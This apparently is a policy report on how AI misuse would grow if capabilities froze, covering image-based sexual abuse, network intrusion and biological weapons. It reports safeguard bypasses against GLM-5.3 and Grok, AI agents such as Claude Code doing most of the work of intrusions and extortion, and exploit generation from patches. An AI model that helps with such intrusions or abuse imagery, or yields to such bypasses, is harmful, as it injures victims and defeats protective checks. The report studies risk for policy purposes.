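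To separate these causes, researchers could give people of similar skill the programming tasks that forum members described in 2026. Some would use a model from mid-2025 and others one from early 2026, and each model would be tested with both the older and the newer coding software. If the older model did nearly as well as the newer one when both were used with the newer software, better models were probably not the main cause. Researchers could also check the forums for whether new users had tried AI before. If most had tried it and given up, that would suggest the models had become good enough for them. If most were trying it for the first time on a friend's advice, imitation would be the better explanation.

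If capabilities stopped improving today, any further spread of the early-2026 Claude models would be diffusion of existing technology, whatever caused the earlier jumps in use. The cause still affects how far adoption would go. Adoption would level off soon after a freeze if each jump needed a better model, but it would keep rising for years if offenders were mainly slow to learn. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes criminals trading prompts, deepfake tools and access to AI instead of building their own models, and that trade could continue without any new model.

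## Sexual image abuse with openly released image models

It is hard to separate the effect of better models from the effect of people taking up existing models late on the cybercrime forums, because the models kept changing. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released for anyone to download in October 2022, offers a cleaner test because a copy saved then is still the same model today. It is the closest real example of a frozen model, although developers kept releasing newer image models alongside it. Sexual abuse of adults and children with openly released image models kept growing for years.

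### A release that nobody could undo

Stability AI released the first public version of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, in August 2022. Its partner Runway published version 1.5 two months later. In November, Stability AI released version 2, having removed most explicit images from the training data, but people who preferred version 1.5 could keep using it.

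In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety group Thorn reported that realistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample of offender communities, but that their number had grown steadily since August 2022. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, counted 20,254 AI images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts judged 2,978 of the 11,108 they examined to be criminal. That December the Stanford group found images of child abuse in the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and recommended that websites stop distributing models based on it unless they had safeguards.

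Runway took down its official copy in August 2024, but this had little effect because other copies already existed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that around the start of 2025 people were still downloading the base model over 3 million times a month from a single site, though most of them presumably had harmless purposes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of release with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o behave badly, OpenAI went back to the previous version.

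### How an unchanged model came to do more harm

Much of the growth came from add-ons, small files that users train to make a base model depict a particular person or subject. Training an add-on takes some skill, but using a downloaded one takes much less. This report counts add-ons as diffusion because they don't take a model past the best ones already deployed. One could also call them a new capability, since they let an old model depict somebody it could not depict before.

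Hawkins and colleagues measured the supply of add-ons and other modified models on two popular model-sharing sites. On one site they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", a tag that almost always marked models for making realistic images of an identifiable person. The first appeared in November 2022, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. By then, the tagged models had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of 2,083 deepfake models from both sites that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

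These are counts of tools, and nobody knows how many images people made with them. A user may download an add-on and never use it, or make thousands of images with it. How many of the tools were meant for sexual images is also unclear. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy" and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw", but the site forbids sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a good reason to avoid those tags.

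Only 2,804 people had uploaded all the celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. The models averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader, so a few skilled people served a very large number of others. The uploaders did not do it for tips, which came to roughly $1,500 in total.

The same site forbids realistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce them. Offenders trade such models elsewhere. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts found 202 on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Some were trained on images of known victims, so they can generate new abuse images of people whose abuse ended years ago.

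"Nudify" services require even less of the user, who supplies an ordinary photo of someone and gets back a fake nude. The network-analysis company Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023, and attributed their growth mainly to open image models. In 2025 the publication Indicator found that 85 nudify websites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and might be earning up to $36 million a year. The two counts used different lists and methods, so they can't establish a trend, but they don't suggest that web traffic multiplied between 2023 and 2025. Traffic may have levelled off, or users may have moved to phone apps and messaging bots.

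The easier services brought in offenders who would probably never have learned to edit photos by hand. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or circulated the images. In South Korea, thousands of fake sexual images spread through more than 200 schools and universities in 2024, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. The harm formula leaves out these new offenders, so a forecast has to count them and their victims directly.

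The best available estimate of the number of victims comes from a survey in 11 countries by UNICEF, the children's-rights network ECPAT and INTERPOL, which IWF cites. It estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some countries, this happened to 1 child in 25. Unlike the counts of images, this estimate doesn't depend on an analyst or a company finding the images, but a single survey can't show growth.

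### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The IWF's figures for 2025 show a modest rise, an explosion or a fall, depending on the unit:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| AI still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | down 35% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |

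The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the figures for reports, and the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the 14% rise. The approximate totals for 2024 are calculated from that rise. They imply that still images fell by about a third, while video grew by more than the total did.

Part of the fall may be due to offenders switching from pictures to video. Some of it may also be chance. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that creators sometimes make large sets of images of the same child, so finding one set more or less could noticeably change a total of a few thousand.

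Still images then rose sharply, with the IWF finding 6,310 in the first half of 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares this with 4,512 in all of 2025, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's own annual figures. At the first-half pace, the 2026 total would be about 2.75 times the 2025 total, but only 1.8 times the 2024 total. A fall of a third followed by a near-tripling fits a smooth adoption curve very poorly, so neither year's change is a sound basis for a forecast.

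The counts are too low, partly because analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or attached data indicates this, so the most realistic AI images can be counted as photographs. This error probably becomes more common as the models improve. IWF also can't see material that offenders keep on their own computers or exchange through encrypted services. But IWF actively searches for abuse material, so the count can rise just because analysts spend more time on AI or find a new forum.

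AI images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images IWF acted on in 2025. Thorn found a similar share in a different sample in 2023, although undetected AI images could make the true share much higher. The extra harm isn't necessarily small. Someone who uses a tool to make an image of a classmate harms a person whom the existing trade in abuse material would never have reached. The AI videos were also more severe, with 65% in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

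Children are also reporting more suspected fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing, and some of the rise may come from more children knowing about the service.

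### Why the American figures rose 300-fold

American companies must report suspected child abuse material to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 320 times the 2023 figure, but most of the 2025 reports do not reflect new offending.

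Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, these concerned possible abuse images that Amazon had detected in AI training data, and they contained nothing police could use to find an offender or a victim. Another version of NCMEC's *Generative AI* page gives "more than 400,000" reports for the same year, apparently because it leaves Amazon out. By that count, the number of reports rose about sixfold from 2024.

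The half-year figures caused the same confusion earlier. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) reported a rise from 6,835 AI-related reports in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, and listed it among "sharp increases in new and evolving crimes". But the 2025 half-year figure is higher than the approximate total for the whole year without Amazon's reports, so those reports almost certainly made up a large part of it.

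A better measure of misuse is the 182,000 reports of people possessing AI abuse material, making it or trying to make it. About 7,000 of these concerned users who had made or possessed it, 30,000 concerned attempts to make it with an uploaded file and a written request, and 145,000 concerned people who used AI on an existing abuse file, where the report included no written request. Another 133,000 reports mentioned AI but didn't include enough information to show what had happened, so some of them may belong with the 182,000.

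Even 182,000 isn't a count of offenders, because one person can generate many reports. A company that starts checking its users' uploads can also produce thousands of reports in a year when behaviour hasn't changed. Similarly, reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in 2025, after the REPORT Act required companies to report it. NCMEC interprets the new figure as a more realistic picture of existing crime.

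Companies also miss a lot of AI material. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. The staff labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, so even if all 158,000 had come from that year, AI material would have been about 1% of the total, similar to the share in the British data.

NCMEC and the IWF see different offenders. Companies can report people who use their online services, but no company monitors someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home, so that person appears in NCMEC's data only if they upload or share the images. The IWF searches the forums and websites where such people distribute images. It would be a mistake to add the two sets of figures together or to use either one to estimate what share of offenders use open models.

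### Grok and the effect of easy access

At the end of December 2025, many people on the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, often beneath the woman's own picture. Hughes and colleagues use the episode to distinguish harm that requires specialist adaptation, such as add-ons, from harm that a product makes possible "out of the box".

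The *New York Times* estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days, and that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men. It estimated about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Both estimates extrapolate from samples, and "sexualised" covers many pictures of people in swimwear that would not meet the IWF's legal test. The 23,000 is therefore not comparable with the IWF's count of 8,029 for a year of child abuse material.

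On 9 January X limited Grok's public image generation to paying subscribers, and the following week it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes. These restrictions clearly reduced the flood of harassing public posts. But when Reuters reporters later tested the chatbot directly, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they had often told it that the person did not consent. There is no good estimate of how much private use continued.

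Nudify services had sold much the same result for years. Grok made it free in an app that hundreds of millions of people already used, and gave each image an audience that included the victim. This report counts the episode as diffusion because it widened access to an existing kind of harm. xAI, Grok's developer, had only recently added the photo-editing feature, and the episode would probably have been smaller if the editor had been clumsier. But image editors able to do the same thing were already in use elsewhere.

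The episode does not fit well with the logistic curve, in which offenders learn from one another over months or years. Use rose about fourteenfold between two nine-day periods, then dropped when xAI changed the rules. A freeze on capabilities would not prevent this kind of jump, since any company could loosen the safeguards on an existing model. Such a jump would be easier to reverse than the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 if the company still controlled the model, as xAI did.

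Grok probably also attracted different people from those who make child abuse images on the dark web. IWF analysts have seen forum members warn one another against online services such as Grok's image tool, because the company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries these services. The two groups do overlap somewhat. In January 2026 the IWF reported finding criminal images that dark-web users said they had made with Grok.

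### How much did newer models contribute?

Newer models certainly contributed to this abuse. Uploads of models for generating images of celebrities jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a more capable open image model. About five months later, at the end of the year, the Flux deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues examined on the main site had 722,000 downloads. Those for Stable Diffusion had 759,000, although many had been available for much longer. In December 2024, 44% of new Flux add-ons on the site depicted real people.

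These figures probably exaggerate Flux's share. The comparison included only models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in the name, and people who made add-ons for the older model may have seen less need to mention it. Together, the two groups were downloaded about 1.5 million times, only a tenth of the total for all celebrity models. Hawkins and colleagues think the rise was mainly caused by cheaper ways of training add-ons. Those methods also worked with Stable Diffusion, so that part of the growth counts as the spread of existing capabilities, even though it coincided with a better model.

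Uploads had already been growing for 21 months before August 2024, and Flux cannot have contributed to that growth. Stability AI released better versions of Stable Diffusion during those months, so not all of the growth came from version 1.5. Model-sharing sites usually record which base model an add-on requires. Researchers could count monthly uploads for each base model to see whether add-ons for 1.5 kept increasing after its successors appeared. This would be the most direct test of whether misuse keeps spreading when the underlying model doesn't change.

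The evidence on which models offenders use is fairly consistent but thin. The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for making child abuse images. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools, but they cite the IWF and Hawkins's group among their sources, so the two accounts partly rest on the same evidence. Neither distinguishes between old and new models.

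The objection is much stronger for video. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still pictures. The first fully synthetic abuse videos that IWF analysts saw, in early 2024, were jerky and unconvincing. The Japan Times reports that the IWF found 1,286 AI videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online to a few newer open-weight models. Almost none of the 3,443 videos from 2025 could have existed if model development had stopped in October 2022.

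A forecast that assumes a freeze today has to count those video models as existing technology. Anyone can already download them, so a strict freeze and a catch-up freeze give nearly the same result here, and the lag of open-weight language models behind closed ones hardly matters. The IWF counted 2,157 videos in the second half of 2025, two-thirds more than in the first half. If video follows the path of still images, it will spread through add-ons, shared catalogues and simple paid services to people who could not run the models themselves, and most of the harm from existing video models is still to come.

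## Network intrusion and the months between closed and open models

People who break into computer networks are worse off than people who make abuse images, who can already download models that do most of what they want. The models that are best at hacking are closed, and open-weight models trail them by several months. Models also improved at hacking very quickly in 2026. Network intrusion is therefore probably the kind of misuse where new capabilities matter most compared with the spread of existing ones.

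### What AI did in documented intrusions

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The agent looked for weak points, helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen files and suggested how much each victim could pay. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Gangs had run this kind of extortion for years, so the main change was that one person could do a team's work. Until around 2025, models were not reliable enough to work inside a network for hours and react to what they found, though a chatbot from 2023 could have written the ransom notes.

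That November, Anthropic described a more ambitious campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few key decisions. Claude also reported login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A 2024 model would probably have failed at this. But state hackers could have attacked the same 30 targets by hand, so the uplift *u* was mostly saved labour, and nobody outside the group knows how many extra intrusions that saving made possible.

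Other cases needed much less from the model. In 2025 Google and Ukrainian officials described malware that used an open-weight model from 2024 to write simple commands for collecting files. They linked the malware to Russian military intelligence. A programmer could have put the same commands in the malware beforehand, so the AI added almost nothing. The number of victims is not public.

Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords rather than software flaws, and moved on when a victim had better defences. This case has by far the highest victim count, although one organisation can own several firewalls. The attack required only planning and scripting, which models from early 2025 could already do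 fairly well.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds an August 2026 case in which suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in one Asian country. The group that Anthropic described in November 2025 had done something similar with a 2025 model, so this attack may not have needed a newer one. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to governments, also lists the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which falls outside the estimate because nobody intended it.

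OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster. Google's threat researchers wrote in February 2026 that they had not yet seen state-backed hackers gain breakthrough abilities from AI. Both companies mostly see only the misuse they catch on their own services, and both wrote before the large improvement in AI hacking ability in April 2026.

All of these intrusions, except possibly the one from August 2026, could have happened even if model development had stopped at the end of 2025. They are few compared with the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received in 2025.

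### Ransom payments and exploited flaws

Ransomware income fell while models were getting better at hacking. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. The number of victims that gangs listed on their own websites rose by about half in 2025, so gangs seem to have attacked more organisations and persuaded fewer of them to pay. AI may have contributed to the extra attacks, and most victims in some surveys blame it, but that wouldn't explain why total payments fell. Payments leave out much of the harm, since a hospital that refuses to pay still has to cancel operations and rebuild its systems.

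Attackers now exploit flaws much sooner, but AI cannot have caused most of the change. Google's estimate of the average time from patch to first exploitation had dropped to five days by 2023, when no public model could reliably write a working exploit. AI can therefore account for at most 12 days of the 70-day fall between 2018 and 2025.

Recorded Future counted 161 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2025 and 215 in the first half of 2026, a rise of a third. AI could be part of the reason, but researchers also disclosed more vulnerabilities, which gave attackers more to choose from.

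Attackers do not seem to have needed AI to find new flaws. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) sees clear evidence that they use AI for phishing, cloning websites and some steps of an attack, but no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws. Sanabria guesses that attackers still make enough money from years-old flaws. That fits Symantec's data, in which attackers avoid work where they can.

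A wave of critical disclosures that some people called "Black October" came a month later. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes overstretched incident responders and an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities, and thinks the strain may mean that the system is working. A disclosure usually means that somebody found a flaw and told the people who can fix it, so the wave is good evidence that AI finds many flaws but much weaker evidence that criminals are exploiting them.

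### Models that find flaws, and who uses them first

Defenders have so far made the most visible use of this ability. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, went much further. Rather than release it to the public, Anthropic gave access to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with roughly 420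 in the previous 14 months. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a wider spike in disclosed flaws after the model's launch.

The same model can write attacks. When Anthropic gave it 18 recent Firefox patches, it identified the underlying flaw and built a working exploit for 8 of them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, where the source code is secret. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits, but fewer. Models from late 2025 already had some of this ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes a test by the security researcher Sean Heelan in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced more than 40 exploits for a previously unknown flaw in a small JavaScript program. Browsers and operating systems are much harder targets, so the test doesn't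 show that those models could have matched Mythos Preview.

Open-weight models caught up within months. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is also strong at building complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, but other researchers also met no resistance.

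*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to exploit the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. No provider's safeguards stopped it. Including preparation, the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, or about $17,000 per version, which a gang could afford more easily than a hobbyist. Similar spending on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. Mozilla has since fixed a second flaw that the most recent attacks depended on.

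This complicates the case for giving defenders early access. About five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and this gap is the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. Its value depends on how fast people install patches. If half of the remaining unpatched users install a patch each month, about 3% are still exposed after five months, but if it takes six months for half to install it, 56% are still exposed. Attackers can also learn where to look from each published fix, so a defender who finds flaws faster than users can patch them may help attackers for a while. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains overall.

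### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. The theft was more than seven times the total ransomware payments Chainalysis counted in 2025, and nearly twice the $3.4 billion it estimates thieves stole from the whole cryptocurrency industry that year. Anyone who measures AI's effect by comparing theft totals for 2025 and 2026 will find a huge increase, even if every other kind of theft stayed the same.

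It is hard to say how much AI added. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so they could steal very large sums before the models of 2026 existed.

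The harm attributable to AI is close to zero if the hackers would have found another way in, and $6.3 billion if the theft was possible only with the AI tool. A cautious compromise, attributing a tenth of the loss to AI, gives $630 million, about 70% of all the losses in AI-tagged complaints to the FBI in 2025. An uncertain judgement about one crime can therefore change a yearly estimate more than any improvement in measuring ordinary fraud.

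Rare large thefts also raise the average annual loss above the loss in a typical year. If a theft of this size happens once a decade, the expected loss is $630 million a year, but the actual loss from such thefts is zero in nine years out of ten. A forecast based on a few quiet years will be too low, and one based on 2026 will be far too high.

The theft also involved a form of diffusion that the adoption share *a* does not measure, since the victim's adoption of AI created the opening. Companies would keep connecting today's models to their internal systems under either freeze, and each badly protected connection would give attackers another way in without any new model.

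### How an index gap becomes a number of months

Closed models' safeguards can limit access to a new hacking ability only until open-weight models gain it too. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were on average 7 points, or about three months, behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 it estimated the gap at 8 points, or four months.

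For the newer figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the latest earlier date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the number of days between the two dates, and it averaged four months over the period.

The result depends on what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so the group recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. The group counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is generous, and the lag would be six months if the open-weight model's central score had to be higher.

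Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scored 151.6, about two points below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on its release in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind under the strict rule, but it had almost certainly caught up under the generous rule because the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

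The rise from three months to four is also weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind. The October estimate was actually 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and it averaged over index scores instead of days. A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models were improving, so the same gap in points can correspond to very different periods. The 8-point gap of May 2026 was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

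Another complication is that the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although nothing about the model had changed. If open-weight developers publish a new leader every *R* days, each one *L*₀ days behind at release, the average lag is

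*L*₀ + *R*/2

With a lag of 64 days at release and a new leader every 90 days, the average lag would be 109 days. Headlines about a new model usually give the lag on its release day, when the lag is shortest.

### Why hacking lags differ from the general index

Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. The second reason matters less for a freeze, because those models would stay unreleased.

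For intrusion, a bigger problem is that a general index mixes hacking with mathematics, science and other skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on hacking directly, using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on the simulated networks it only matched one from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the lag on hacking seems to have shortened.

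The tests of long attacks are probably better evidence about autonomous intrusion, but there are fewer of them, and the networks had no human defenders. NIST, the American standards agency, published results from one of the same networks. GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17, and the best American models completed 28.5. A criminal may earn nothing from an attack that stalls at step 17, so a lag of a few months can still determine whether a model is useful for intrusion.

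A single benchmark can hide the gap between open and closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities and beat two leading American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained it specifically on hacking tasks. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index, against 171 for the leaders, which put it six to seven months behind in October. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

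Price and hardware create a further delay. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because small models are more likely to do well on popular benchmarks than on other work. The estimates so far are:

| Who measured what | When | Lag behind the leading models |
|---|---|---|
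| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Raschka, a different general index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | almost 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, models for one gaming card | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

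None of these figures measures how soon criminals use a model. Criminals can take an interest quickly. A security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its safeguards. But members of such forums talked about AI for years before many of them found much use for it in hacking.

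### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to make the open-weight model less useful to attackers before publishing it by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

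The removal therefore undid 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. Most of the ability must have come from something else, presumably general skill at programming and long tasks. Developers may not be able to make a model that is excellent at writing software but bad at attacking it.

How much the cut hinders an attacker depends on the attack. If failures are random, an attacker who can try again loses little, since two attempts at 81% succeed at least once 96% of the time. If the model always fails on the same tasks, trying again doesn't help. For an attack with five steps that must all succeed, a success rate of 90.5% per step gives 61% overall, while 81% gives 35%, so the cut would prevent over two-fifths of the successes. Kimi K3's 33% would give only 0.4% overall, so even the reduced model would be a large improvement on its predecessor. Real attacks don't consist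 of independent steps with equal odds, so these figures only illustrate how much the effect of the same 9.5-point cut can vary.

Independent tests suggest that the model is still very capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. It was the first open-weight model to match the closed model on these networks. Its weights were published in November, about five months after June, so the lag between closed and open models in hacking ability had stayed roughly the same despite the removal.

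The removal is also easier to undo than it would be on a closed model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further on hacking material. That takes more skill than switching off refusals, and nobody has shown how much of the lost ability it would restore. Attackers may not bother, because they can use GLM-5.3 instead. As with Cobalt Strike, weakening one tool prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do with the next best one.

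Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which used much more computing power. A freeze that only stopped companies from training new base models would therefore have allowed the entire jump from 33% to 81%.

### How the strict and catch-up freezes diverge

Without a freeze, both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe continue in hacking. GLM-5.3 approached the hacking ability of the April 2026 models (the access effect) while the leading models moved further ahead (the performance effect). A catch-up freeze ends only the performance effect. A strict freeze ends both for the models themselves, although the price of running them can still fall.

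Those prices are already low. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for people who want to run a model without an outside provider. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of about 44 of the best gaming graphics cards even if compressed to half a byte each.

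Under a strict freeze, an intruder can choose between the best open-weight model and a better closed one whose safeguards get in the way. Let *u*ₒ be the uplift from the open-weight model, *u*꜀ the uplift from the closed model without safeguards, and *s* the fraction of that uplift that remains once safeguards have done their work. The intruder picks whichever is greater:

*u* = max(*u*ₒ, *s* × *u*꜀)

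Under a catch-up freeze, the uplift rises to *u*꜀ once somebody publishes an open-weight model as good as the closed one. The examples here use invented values of 0.3 for *u*ₒ and 0.5 for *u*꜀. If safeguards leave a fifth of the closed model's uplift (*s* = 0.2), the intruder uses the open-weight model, and catching up raises the harm per adopter by two-thirds. If they leave four-fifths (*s* = 0.8), the intruder uses the closed model, and catching up raises the harm by a quarter. If safeguards don't work at all (*s* = 1), the two freezes give the same result. In 2025 *s* was well above zero, since intruders got a closed model to do most of their work, though newer safeguards seem stronger.

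Based on the recent hacking estimates, an open-weight developer would reach the ceiling about four to seven months into a catch-up freeze, so the two freezes would differ for more than four years of a five-year forecast. The wait could be longer if developers held back their weights, but they have done little of this so far. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of announcing it.

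With a freeze at the end of 2025, Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 would not exist. Without them, the cheap attacks on Firefox would not have happened, and defenders would have missed most of the 10,000 flaws they found. But a freeze would have prevented few of the documented intrusions, because attackers used 2025 models for those and mostly went on exploiting old flaws and weak passwords in 2026. The harm from AI-assisted intrusion so far has come mainly from the spread of older abilities, and harm from newer ones is still mostly a prediction.

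A freeze today would start with much more unused ability. Attackers could spend years learning to use Kimi K3.1 Pro and writing better software around it. Under a strict freeze, defenders would have access to stronger closed models throughout and could use them to find flaws that attackers' models miss. Under a catch-up freeze, defenders would lose that advantage within months, and the outcome would depend on whether they could install fixes before attackers read them and learned how to exploit the flaws.

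## Help with biological weapons

There seem to be no publicly documented biological attacks in which AI made a difference, whereas a handful of incidents exist for network intrusion. The closest thing to an incident record is five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes them as scientists using Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic blocked the conversations. We can't estimate an adoption share from five cases at one company, and much legitimate research on dangerous diseases would look similar to these cases.

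The harm formula also needs adjusting for biological attacks, because baseline harm *B* is a small yearly probability of a very large loss, rather than a large total that arises every year as it is for fraud. The harm attributable to AI is the amount AI adds to that probability, multiplied by the size of the loss. Controlled trials measure how much AI helps people with parts of the work, and experts forecast how much that help changes the probability.

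### Trials on paper

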